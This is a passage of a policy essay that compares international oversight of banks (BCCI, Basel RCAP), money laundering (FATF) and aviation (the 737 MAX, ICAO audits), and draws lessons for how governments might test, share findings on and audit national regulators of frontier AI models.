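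The 1983 text also included *consolidated supervision*, which requires the home supervisor to judge a bank on all its business worldwide. The Basel Committee had adopted this principle in 1978. Without it, a bank could hide a loss by selling a worthless $100 million loan to its own Caribbean affiliate at full price the day before the accounts close. Only a supervisor who saw both sets of books would find the loss.

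The structure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) made concealment easy. Its holding company and one of its two main banks were in Luxembourg, the other main bank was in the Cayman Islands, and its branches were in more than 70 countries. GAO explains that BCCI could move transactions from one subsidiary's accounts to those of units abroad, out of sight of supervisors and auditors. Under the Concordat, Luxembourg's regulator was responsible for the whole group, but it later told a British parliamentary committee that 98% of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction.

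Supervisors had known about the problem for years. New York State turned BCCI away in 1976 because the bank had no suitable main regulator. In 1985 Luxembourg told the other authorities that it could not fill that role, and suggested that BCCI incorporate separately in Britain so that the Bank of England could take over. No other authority took the lead. Instead, Britain, Luxembourg, Switzerland and Spain set up a *college of supervisors* to share information, which first met in May 1988, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of the British Parliament. The college had been hard to set up earlier because BCCI did not have one auditor for the whole group until late 1987.

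Regulators around the world seized BCCI in July 1991. The parliamentary committee concluded that a college of regulators could help spread information but could not replace a lead regulator. A minister acknowledged that a separate inquiry under Sir Thomas Bingham had made "significant criticisms" of the Bank of England (Hansard, 1992).

Since the principle of consolidated supervision was already 13 years old, the Basel Committee concentrated on getting supervisors to apply it. Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), a host supervisor should admit a foreign bank only after checking three things:

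- The home supervisor is capable of consolidated supervision. The host should consider its legal powers, its administrative practices and their past dealings. A capable home supervisor verifies the group's worldwide figures and can forbid corporate structures that get in the way of supervision.
- The home supervisor has agreed to the bank's expansion abroad.
- Each supervisor can gather information from its own banks' offices in the other's country.

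If the home supervisor falls short and is not working to improve, the host should refuse entry or supervise the local offices itself. The standards also treat silence as acceptance of the Concordat's division of work, so an authority that does nothing cannot later say it thought someone else was in charge, which is roughly what happened with BCCI.

Some governments went further. A 1991 American law required foreign banks to be under consolidated supervision at home before opening a branch in the United States, and it allowed less discretion than the Basel text does. In 1995 the EU required a bank to have its head office in the country where it was registered, which would have ruled out BCCI's arrangement in Luxembourg.

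The 1992 standards were difficult to apply. A working group set up to address this made 29 recommendations (Basel Committee (1996)), which supervisors from 140 countries later endorsed. GAO had already suggested a likely cause, which was that supervisors lacked complete information about how their foreign colleagues worked. A host could therefore easily misjudge a home supervisor that had good laws but few inspectors.

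### The Boeing 737 MAX

BCCI's home supervisor was small and overwhelmed. In aviation, trust in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) broke down even though it had long been the field's leading authority.

In 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX, an update of an airliner that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

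The most useful account of the certification is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up the review panel after the crashes, with members from nine foreign authorities, NASA and the FAA.

The FAA authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. By late 2016 they were responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans. The panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry and that heavy delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays involved. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

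Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns, but during this process extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The safety documents did not consistently reflect these changes, and none of those Boeing submitted contained an evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would react immediately to an unwanted movement. With the FAA's agreement, Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA officials who assessed training needs were not fully aware of what the system did.

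The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. A foreign authority that relied on the FAA's findings had little chance of discovering a danger that the FAA had missed. Brazil's authority was a partial exception. It listed the flight-control software MCAS among the differences from the earlier 737 that pilots had to learn about, but it does not seem to have noticed how dangerous the system could be.

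Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing another 157, for a total of 346. On both flights, a single faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. FAA (2021) lists the reliance on one sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

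After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to such a malfunction but let the aircraft keep flying. In a December 2018 risk analysis, it estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the design. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing.

**The groundings.** Other countries normally wait for the authority that certified the design. This time they acted first:

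| March 2019 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the aircraft, followed by Indonesia. The FAA says that it remains airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the EU suspend flights. The FAA says that it sees no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | Canada closes its airspace to the aircraft, and the United States grounds it a few hours later |

The FAA said that no foreign authority had given it data to justify a grounding, which was a reasonable objection because investigators had not yet analysed the flight recorders. But a new model had crashed twice in under five months in apparently similar circumstances, and a mistaken grounding would have done far less harm than a third crash. The other countries could act quickly because they had kept the power to stop flights in their own airspace when they recognised the FAA's certificate.

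The joint review panel's most general finding was that an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe, because complex systems interact in ways rule-makers did not foresee. American law let Boeing limit the new assessment to the parts of the old 737 it had changed and the areas those changes affected. The panel concluded that the FAA had followed this procedure properly, but that the procedure did not adequately cover the cumulative effect of many changes.

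Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) puts more of the blame on Boeing for not briefing regulators adequately. The panel's findings support both criticisms. Its review was limited, as it met in person for only four weeks, did not examine the whole aircraft, and compiled its members' recommendations without requiring them to agree. But the FAA chose the terms of the review and was still criticized, which makes the findings more credible. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the report a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy.

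The FAA cleared a modified 737 MAX on 18 November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and no longer repeats its command unchecked. This time EASA assessed the changes itself instead of leaving their approval to the FAA. It reviewed the flight controls more broadly, conducted its own test flights, and gave its approval on 27 January 2021. Canada also did its own review and added a procedure for silencing a false stall warning. China did not approve the changes until December 2021.

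EASA said it would examine safety-critical parts of future American designs more closely, and it did so with the flight controls of Boeing's 777X. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on the agency's behalf.

These checks cause delays. For ten weeks, an American airline could fly the modified aircraft within the United States but not to Spain. If every authority insisted on a full review of every design, manufacturers would wait years, and small authorities would lack the engineers to do it. EASA has made a reasonable compromise. It still relies on the FAA for routine matters but does its own review of the systems most likely to cause a crash.

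### What AI institutes have tested together

No country yet issues a safety certificate for frontier AI that another could recognise. Governments have instead begun to compare their testing methods through a network of public AI institutes founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). The network had published three joint exercises by mid-2025:

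| Date | Subject | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | General knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | How well models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| July 2025 | Agents, meaning AI systems that plan and use tools: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan |

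The purpose of the language exercise was to find a better, shared way of testing models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The EU's AI Office reports that it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in the exercise on agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

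Reliance on another country's supervisor depends on comparing test methods. Suppose a supervisor in London lets an agent take 100 steps to break into a test computer and finds it succeeds 40% of the time, while one in Tokyo allows 20 steps and finds 10%. If each publishes only its percentage, officials in a third country would think the two disagree about the model, when they may only have used different settings.

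The exercises are still far from mutual recognition. The institutes were refining their methods, and none was deciding whether a company could release a model. The UK AI Security Institute does not name the United States among the nine participants in the exercise on agents, although most leading developers are American.

The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and concentrated on the science of evaluation. In December 2025 its members met companies and technical organisations in San Diego to discuss automated tests. NIST, the American standards agency, describes the outcome as a "preliminary consensus" and adds that the American institute will continue to advocate for US interests (NIST, 2026). Such advocacy is normal in a negotiation over standards, but a foreign government would want to know whether the institute would report a serious problem in an American model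 shortly before launch.

### How much evaluators can see

The institutes' access to unreleased models has mostly depended on the companies' consent. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published their findings. The tests covered biological and cyber capabilities, among others. Two governments had examined the same products before release, which is more than EASA did with MCAS. But the companies had volunteered, the institutes had limited time, and neither institute could have blocked a release.

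The network's first exercise avoided the problem of consent by using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. It therefore did not test whether foreign institutes could get access to a company's secret models. What an evaluator can discover depends on the kind of access it gets:

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The product that customers use | Whether the safeguards stop ordinary misuse | What the model can do if someone gets around them |
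| A version with fewer safeguards | Whether the model has dangerous abilities | How it acquired them, and whether the company later changed it |
| Weights, training records and staff | How the company built the model and how it uses it internally | Anything that the company conceals or has not noticed itself |

The EU is moving beyond voluntary access with the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. This power could make the Commission a supervisor that other countries rely on, but those outside the EU have no right to see its findings.

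### Conditions for relying on a foreign AI regulator

A country would need the evidence behind a foreign regulator's approval as well as the approval. For an AI model, this means the test settings, the detailed results and a list of what the company has changed since the tests. Developers often build a new version by training an existing model further, and they may argue that only the differences need testing. The 737 MAX is a warning against accepting that argument too readily. Several small changes to a model's training, tools and memory could together let it do something that none of them would alone.

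The foreign regulator also has to be independent of the company. AI regulators will probably delegate some testing to developers, because nobody else knows the models as well. That may be acceptable if the regulator's own staff understand the most dangerous capabilities, and if company employees can speak to them without fear of punishment, as the joint review recommended for Boeing. A country relying on the regulator could reasonably ask which results the regulator had reproduced itself, because if it had reproduced none, the country would be relying on the company.

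Even a good regulator makes mistakes, so other countries should keep the right to run a second check and to refuse a model. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, could use this right effectively for aircraft because Boeing needs European customers. A small country that refuses a frontier model may only deprive its own companies of it, and developers may not wait for its tests. It would do better to share a testing laboratory with other importing countries, because together they could offer a market that developers would not want to lose.

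Regulators have to share reports of AI incidents faster than they share reports in aviation. The 1983 Concordat asks home and host supervisors to inform each other immediately of serious problems, and the joint review urged the FAA to share as much safety information as possible after an accident. More than four months passed between the two MAX crashes, which gave the FAA time to warn others. If someone finds a way to make a widely used AI model help with cyberattacks, others could use the same method in dozens of countries the same day. European and Californian laws require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, but neither requires those authorities to warn regulators in the rest of the world.

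Like BCCI, an AI developer could spread its operations across countries. It could register in a small country, train its models in a second and sell them in a hundred others. A host country could apply the 1992 banking rule and refuse the company's models unless some regulator could inspect all its training and internal use worldwide. The host should settle this before admitting the company, because by the time Luxembourg asked for help with BCCI, the bank had grown into a problem that no supervisor wanted to take on.

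### Trade secrets and copied weights

The joint review of the 737 MAX spent two weeks studying certification documents and related data held by Boeing. Its members included officials from China, which was developing a competing airliner. The American government seems very unlikely to let Chinese officials spend two weeks with OpenAI's training records. Concern about this kind of access led Trager and colleagues to prefer national regulators to international inspectors.

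The difference comes partly from rivalry between the two countries and partly from the technology. Someone who copies Boeing's documents still needs factories, suppliers and years of practice to build a safe airliner, whereas a copy of a model's weights is the finished product and needs only enough chips to run.

To reduce the risk, a foreign evaluator could send its tests to the home regulator, which would run them and return the answers. The evaluator could also test the model over a secure connection without being able to download it, or read documents in a guarded room and take out only notes that the company had cleared. But the more the home country controls what evaluators see, the more they have to trust it, even though the purpose of the evaluation is to find out whether they should. Testing over a secure connection is probably the best place to start, because the evaluator chooses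 the questions and sees the answers without handling the weights.

Copied weights also make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model the way authorities grounded the 737 MAX. They knew where all 387 aircraft in service were and could keep them on the ground until Boeing had fixed them. If thieves copy a model, or its developer publishes the weights, nobody can find and switch off every copy. A host country that discovers a danger by then can protect its hospitals and power grid, but it cannot undo the foreign regulator's mistake. It would therefore need to be satisfied with the developer's security before the model is finished, months earlier than an importing aviation authority has to approve an aircraft.

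## Evaluating the national supervisors

Few countries have the staff to judge every foreign supervisor themselves, so the Basel Committee, the FATF and ICAO evaluate supervisors on behalf of all their members. The three bodies differ mainly in how much they examine beyond the text of the law.

| | RCAP (banking) | Mutual evaluation (money laundering) | USOAP (air safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Experts from other members, led by a senior official | Officials from other countries, with FATF staff | ICAO staff and auditors lent by states |
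| Main evidence | Rule texts and data from banks | Laws, statistics, case files and interviews | Answers to several hundred questions, checked against documents and on site |
| Duration | About 12 months | About 18 months | Depends on how much aviation the state has |
| Result | One of four grades | Ratings for 40 Recommendations and 11 outcomes | A percentage, plus warnings of urgent dangers |
| Final decision | The Committee, by consensus | The Plenary, by consensus | ICAO |

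### A grade for the rulebook

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the banking procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The Committee's Secretary General chooses a team leader, and the secretariat chooses the assessors. A review of the revised risk-weight rules typically needs six.
2. The country compares its own rules with the standard and sends in the result.
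3. Two assessors work on each part of the rules. One compares them with the Basel text line by line and lists every possible departure, and the other removes those that make no practical difference.
4. The team estimates how much the remaining departures matter, using data from banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.
5. The team proposes grades, and the country comments on the draft. The country can still correct its rules until a cut-off date nearly three months before publication.
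6. A separate group of reviewers checks the draft, and the Committee approves it. The country under review may speak at that meeting but has no part in the decision. Members who disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote.

Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is 10%. If a national discount for loans to small firms cuts the risk-weighted assets to $95 billion, the bank reports 10.5% but is no safer. The team adds up such effects and considers whether they could become more serious within three years.

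The grade depends on the combined effect of the departures on financial stability and on fair competition between countries' banks:

| Grade | Effect of the departures |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant ("materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the lowest component grade. A country that later amends its rules can ask for a better grade. The secretariat then makes a recommendation, and the Committee decides.

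RCAP assessors check only a country's rules, not whether banks follow them or whether the supervisor enforces them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank review supervision separately, using the Committee's core principles. A country with excellent rules but very few bank inspectors could therefore get the top grade from RCAP and a very poor report from the IMF.

### Laws and results

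The FATF combines both kinds of review. Its evaluation teams usually include a legal expert, a financial supervisor and someone from law enforcement. The country sends the team its laws, statistics and case examples, and the team spends two or three weeks there interviewing officials, banks and other businesses. The Plenary debates the draft, so a government that dislikes a rating can argue for a better one in front of its peers.

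The team rates *technical compliance*, meaning whether the country has the necessary laws and institutions, on a four-level scale from compliant to non-compliant for each of the 40 Recommendations. It also rates *effectiveness* as high, substantial, moderate or low for each of 11 outcomes, which include supervision, prosecutions, confiscation and cooperation with other countries.

For example, a country might be compliant on confiscation because its courts can seize any criminal's property. But if they seized $2 million in a year when drug dealers made $1 billion, the team would probably rate its effectiveness as low.

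A country can ask for a higher technical rating as soon as it has changed its law, but its effectiveness ratings normally stay the same until the next full evaluation. This is sensible because a new law takes years to produce results, but it also makes legislation the quickest way for a government to improve its record, even if the government later weakens the law, as the United States did with its law on company ownership.

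### ICAO's questions

ICAO's auditors work through a list of *protocol questions*. For the audits of 2022 to 2024 there were 790, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Each question belongs to one of eight subjects, such as airports or pilots' licences, and to one of eight *critical elements* that every oversight system needs:

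| What the state has to establish | What the state has to do with it |
|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 6. License and certify people, aircraft and companies |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 7. Keep inspecting them afterwards |
| 3. An authority with clear duties and enough money | 8. Resolve the safety problems that it finds |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | |
| 5. Guidance, tools and safety information | |

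ICAO chooses which states to audit each year by looking at their earlier results, their air traffic and their progress on known problems. The auditors mark a question "not satisfactory" if the state cannot show enough evidence that it complies, and they leave out questions that do not apply. A country that builds no aircraft, for example, can skip many of the questions about aircraft design. The score is

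effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100%

A state's score rises only after the state corrects the problem and ICAO verifies the evidence. ICAO can often check a new regulation or procedure from its headquarters, but it generally has to send a team to check whether inspectors are using it.

Besides scoring states by percentage, ICAO declares a *significant safety concern* when a state lets an airline or other licence holder operate below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. It gives the details to all its members so they can protect their own passengers. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained unresolved in six states, which ICAO (2025) lists as Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

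### Two states with 69%

The need for a separate warning becomes clear if two imaginary states each have 700 applicable questions and 483 satisfactory answers:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, staff and guidance (500 questions) | 335 (67%) | 425 (85%) |
| Licensing, inspection and resolving problems (200 questions) | 148 (74%) | 58 (29%) |
| Overall (700 questions) | 483 (69%) | 483 (69%) |

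State A has old regulations and untidy training records, but its inspectors visit the airlines and ground unsafe aircraft. State B has modern laws but seldom uses them. Its authority knows that an airline has been skipping engine checks and lets it keep flying. If this causes one unsatisfactory answer, State B's score falls by 0.14 percentage points, the same amount that State A loses for an outdated manual.

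ICAO would declare a significant safety concern about State B whatever its score. It also calculates separate scores for the last three critical elements and for a set of priority questions on the matters that most affect operational safety. A government deciding whether to trust a foreign authority should look at these before the average.

### Better laws than enforcement

ICAO reports an average score of 68.67% at the end of 2024, about six points higher than in 2014. Its report to the 2025 Assembly gives 67.71% for the same date, perhaps because the two averages cover different groups of states. ICAO gives 69% for 2025. The two 2024 figures differ by more than the rise from 68.67% to 69%, so that rise is weak evidence of improvement.

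The weakest subjects at the end of 2024 were accident investigation, at 56.05%, and airports, at 66.38%. Among the critical elements, states scored lowest on resolving safety problems (57.14%), continuing inspections (63.07%) and qualified staff (63.21%).

States have also improved their laws and institutions faster than their enforcement. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score rose by 9.6 points on the first five critical elements and by about 3.7 on the last three. The contrast is greatest in West and Central Africa, where states averaged 82.63% on aviation law and 35.68% on resolving safety problems. Enforcement requires the authority to keep paying inspectors long after the law is passed, and airlines may offer them higher salaries.

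The FATF's results show a similar gap. In a 2022 review of its evaluations, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. The Basel Institute on Governance, a non-profit unconnected with the Basel Committee, converts the FATF's effectiveness ratings into percentages, and the average for 2023 was 28%. The two figures use different scales, so they can be compared only roughly. The figures on company ownership are easier to compare. About half of countries had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were applying them effectively.

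Both regimes would have looked much more successful than they are if evaluators had assessed only the law. RCAP assesses only the law, so even a full set of top grades would be little evidence of good bank supervision.

### The EU's grade in 2014

In December 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant". According to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded*, the overall grade rested on 14 components. The EU did well on most of them, but two pulled the grade down:

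- The EU received the lowest grade, non-compliant, for its rules on derivatives. It had exempted certain trades from the capital charge for losses when the other party's credit worsens.
- It was materially non-compliant on banks' own credit-risk models, mainly because of how it treated loans to small firms, larger companies and governments.

The same day, the Committee published its report on the United States, which it found largely compliant. Every other jurisdiction reviewed by then was compliant, as Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* pointed out.

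The European Commission replied that all 20 banks in the assessment had more capital than the required minimum, according to Mondaq's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework*. This did not really answer the criticism, because a bank can more easily exceed the minimum if its government has lowered it.

The rating agency Fitch noted that correcting all the main faults would require a change in EU law (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). The EU amended that law in 2019 and 2024. But it kept the exemption for derivatives with ordinary companies, and in 2019 it extended the discount for loans to small firms, because European politicians cared more about cheap credit for businesses than about a better grade from the Basel Committee.

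Other reviews have had more effect. *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, an article on Risk.net, reports that countries had dealt with most of the 98 flaws the Committee had found in national rules. The cut-off date probably helps, because a regulator that corrects a mistake in time keeps it out of the final report. Peer evaluation therefore seems to work well on oversights and minor concessions, but less well when a legislature has deliberately departed from the standard and would have to disappoint voters or companies to comply.

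### The banks' objection

American banks complain that RCAP pays too much attention to wording. Carney (2025) makes this case for the American Bankers Association in *Modernizing the Basel Committee’s RCAP*. His best example is the treatment of securitisations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors in slices. The Basel method uses credit ratings, which American regulators may not rely on, so they wrote their own formula, which required more capital on average. The 2014 review still counted the formula as a departure from the Basel standard.

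Carney also lists American requirements that go beyond the Basel minimum, such as an extra surcharge for the largest banks and demanding stress tests. RCAP assessors accept stricter rules as compliant but do not let them offset weaker ones elsewhere. Carney would have them look at the total capital a country requires.

The complaint about securitisations is reasonable, but counting only total capital would go too far. Suppose a country requires 12% capital instead of 8% but gives loans to property developers a risk weight of zero. Its banks would look strong in total, yet they could lend without limit to developers and hold no capital against losses on those loans. Foreign supervisors would also find it harder to compare banks if each country offset different weaknesses in different ways.

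Under the Committee's November 2025 handbook, assessors are to put substance before form and the separate reviewers are to check that they do, but the ban on offsetting remains. Carney's argument has meanwhile become weaker, because the American agencies have proposed lowering capital requirements. He had suggested removing the extra rules as an alternative to getting credit for them.

### Do the scores predict anything?

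ICAO presents a long-term comparison as evidence that its audits help. It took the lowest annual fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999, when the audits began, and calculated how many fatal accidents would have occurred at that rate as flights increased. The actual number was well below the projection.

The comparison shows that flying became much safer, but not how much of the improvement came from the audits. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved in the same years, and ICAO itself credits several causes. Accident rates had also been falling before 1999, so a projection that holds the rate constant was likely to be too pessimistic.

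A better test would be whether countries with low scores later have more accidents. But rich countries tend to have higher scores, newer aircraft and better airports, so a simple correlation would not show whether good oversight had prevented any crashes. Fatal accidents are also rare. In 2025 there were four on 38 million scheduled flights, or about 0.11 per million. At that rate, a country with 100,000 flights a year would average one fatal accident every 90 years. If bad oversight tripled the risk, it would average one every 30 years, and a researcher could watch the country for a decade without seeing any difference.

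Even the worldwide totals vary sharply from year to year. ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people.

A high audit score does not guarantee safety. South Korea scored almost 99% in a 2008 audit, among the best results in the world. In December 2024 a Jeju Air airliner landed at Muan in South Korea with its wheels up, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported navigation equipment, killing 179 people. One crash 16 years later does not prove the audit wrong, but the country was supposed to oversee the airport where the structure stood.

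In a comparable case from banking, the Basel Committee had found Switzerland's capital rules compliant. Credit Suisse reported a capital ratio of about 14% at the end of 2022, far above the minimum, but three months later the Swiss government had to arrange its rescue by UBS. Customers had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses. The Swiss supervisor afterwards asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks. The Committee's RCAP reviews do not examine such powers.

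Whether compliance reduces crime is most sharply disputed for money laundering. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy as a whole has almost no effect on criminals' finances. He estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of some $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than a hundred times the amount recovered on compliance. Europol reported a higher but still low rate for the EU, where countries confiscated about 1% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014.

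Defenders of the policy answer that confiscation is the wrong measure. The rules may deter some crimes, make laundering more expensive, and give the police evidence for other cases. A bank's report about a suspicious payment might lead to the arrest of a people smuggler even if nobody recovers the money. These benefits could be large, but nobody has measured them well. Pol's percentage is also uncertain, because the amount of criminal money isn't known with much accuracy. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, who have studied the FATF's evaluations, concluded in 2018 that the system could not be properly evaluated without better data.

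The FATF's effectiveness ratings only partly fill the gap. They cover results that a government can count, such as prosecutions and confiscations, but not whether these reduce crime.

A more direct test is to try breaking the rules. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,000 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries, posing as customers who wanted to stay anonymous. Almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and about a fifth asked for none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Many people would have guessed the opposite, and reading the law would not have shown them otherwise.

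The evidence therefore supports using scores to identify authorities that lack inspectors or never punish anyone. Scores are much less reliable as forecasts of accidents, bank failures or crime.

### Evaluations that go out of date

A good evaluation also loses value as rules and staff change. ICAO carried out 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024. At 12 a year, it would need almost 16 years to re-audit all 187 states it has audited at least once, although it updates some scores with smaller checks in between.

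Scores can change a great deal in that time. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, 17 states lost an average of 17 points, while 25 gained an average of 11. A state with an old score of 75% might now be at 58%. The official in charge of the programme says in ICAO's *Insight* (2026) that there is a clear need to explore time limits on old results, though ICAO has not decided to introduce them.

States can lengthen the delay by postponing their audits. ICAO completed 20 audits and other activities in 2025 and recorded seven postponements. A late request to postpone often leaves ICAO too little time to prepare an audit of another state. Under its latest manual, ICAO can respond to a postponement by demanding information and, if necessary, declaring a significant safety concern.

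The FATF's current round of evaluations, which began in 2024, is meant to take six years, compared with about ten for the previous one. RCAP has no fixed cycle and takes one group of standards at a time. The Committee published its first reports on the leverage ratio in October 2026. The revised risk-weight rules will take longer, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions* (2025):

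| Expected report on the risk-weight rules | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Hong Kong |
| Late 2027 | Japan, Korea, Singapore |
| First half of 2028 | Saudi Arabia |
| Late 2028 | Australia, Canada, Indonesia, United Kingdom |
| First half of 2029 | European Union, Switzerland, United States |
| Late 2029 | Argentina, Brazil, China, India |
| First half of 2030 | Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye |

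The American report will therefore appear more than 11 years after the Committee agreed most of the standard, and more than 14 years after its last review of American capital rules. The Committee has not reviewed the American rules requiring banks to hold enough liquid assets for a 30-day crisis since 2017. In 2019, regulators relaxed those rules for banks such as Silicon Valley Bank, but the Committee's published grade did not change.

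The Committee has taken a useful precaution for the risk-weight rules. It will automatically grade a member non-compliant, without waiting for an assessment team to visit, if the member has not published all its final rules by 1 January 2028. It will remove the grade once the member publishes them.

### Auditing an AI regulator

An auditor of a national AI regulator would need to look at its decisions as well as its laws. ICAO's critical elements suggest most of the subjects:

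| Subject | What the auditor would examine | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Powers | The law, and every occasion on which the regulator used it | The regulator can delay a release but has never asked for a change |
| Staff | Qualifications, pay, and moves to and from AI companies | Nobody can repeat a company's test without its help |
| Coverage | The regulator's list of developers and models, compared with data-centre records and other sources | A large training run is missing from the list |
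| Release decisions | Complete files on models that the auditor chooses | The regulator gave its approval before the results arrived |
| Monitoring | Checks on models after release and on their use inside the company | The regulator has not looked at a model since approving it |
| Incidents | Each serious report, from arrival to correction | Known problems stay open for months |

A regulator's files would probably be the best evidence of how well it supervises. Suppose a regulator approved 20 models in a year. Auditors could pick four without warning, read the test results, ask staff why they accepted them, and have one important test run again. If the regulator had approved a model despite a failed cyberattack test, the auditors would want to see who overruled the result and why.

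They could also borrow the method of *Global Shell Games*. With one senior official's consent, they might send the regulator a realistic but invented incident report and measure how long it took to reach someone who could act. A procedure that promises an answer within 24 hours is of little use if nobody reads the report until after the weekend.

The auditors should report on laws and practice separately instead of giving a single score. An AI regulator could score 95% on its laws, staffing and paperwork and still have let one company release a model that helps people make biological weapons. The auditors should also warn other governments at once about any danger that cannot wait for the final report.

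A six-year cycle like the FATF's would be far too slow for countries with frontier developers. A company that releases a model every three months would release 24 between evaluations. A full audit every year might be realistic for the few countries where companies train frontier models, with an extra visit after a serious incident or a major change in the law. Countries that only use foreign models could have a shorter audit every four years, mainly on incident reports and their ability to restrict a dangerous product. Every rating should expire on a set date, so that a government could not keep a good one by postponing the next visit.

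The number of auditors is less of a problem than their independence. If auditing three countries took eight people ten weeks per country each year, that would be 240 person-weeks of work. Auditing five of another 20 countries each year, with four people spending three weeks on each, would add 60 person-weeks. Seven full-time auditors working about 43 weeks a year could do all of it. ICAO has a roster of 114 auditors for its 193 members.

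The auditors would have to understand frontier models, and many people who do either work for AI companies or hope to. Others work for governments that want those companies' secrets. A permanent international staff would be more independent than officials on loan, but its knowledge would soon become outdated without new recruits. A mixed team therefore seems best, with permanent leaders and specialists seconded from several national AI institutes. The regime could bar anyone who had recently worked for a company in the country under audit, and let that country object to a limited number of proposed auditors.

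Aviation offers some encouragement, since ICAO audited both China and the United States in 2024, and both second staff to the audit programme for long periods. They accept this partly because the auditors study how an authority does its job and have little need to see Boeing's or its Chinese competitor's designs. An AI auditor could not so easily study a regulator's work without seeing sensitive technical details, since the regulator's file on a model may describe exactly how to make it dangerous. If auditors could read such files only in a guarded room, other governments would have to trust their conclusions without checking the evidence themselves, so it would be very important for the team to come from more than one group of allies.

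## Penalising failure through market access

An audit that finds a weak regulator changes little unless the country suffers consequences, and none of the three bodies can fine a country. They can publish bad results and issue warnings, but any further penalty has to come from banks, investors or other governments.

| Regime | Trigger | Who imposes the penalty | What the country can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
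| Money laundering | FATF listing | Foreign banks, investors and some governments | Payments, loans and investment |
| Air safety | A foreign government's assessment, which may draw on ICAO's audits | Countries that its airlines fly to | New routes, or all flights to that market |
| Banking | Poor RCAP grade | Host supervisors and investors, if they choose to react | Its banks' access to foreign markets or to cheap funding |

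### On and off the grey list

A country usually reaches the grey list through its mutual evaluation. *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (Maslen, 2023) describes the rules in force at the time. Under those rules, the FATF examined more closely any country that fell well short on 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or had low effectiveness on six or more of the 11 outcomes. The country then had a year to correct the problems. If it did not, the FATF listed it and agreed an action plan with its government. Most countries need two to five years to complete the plan.

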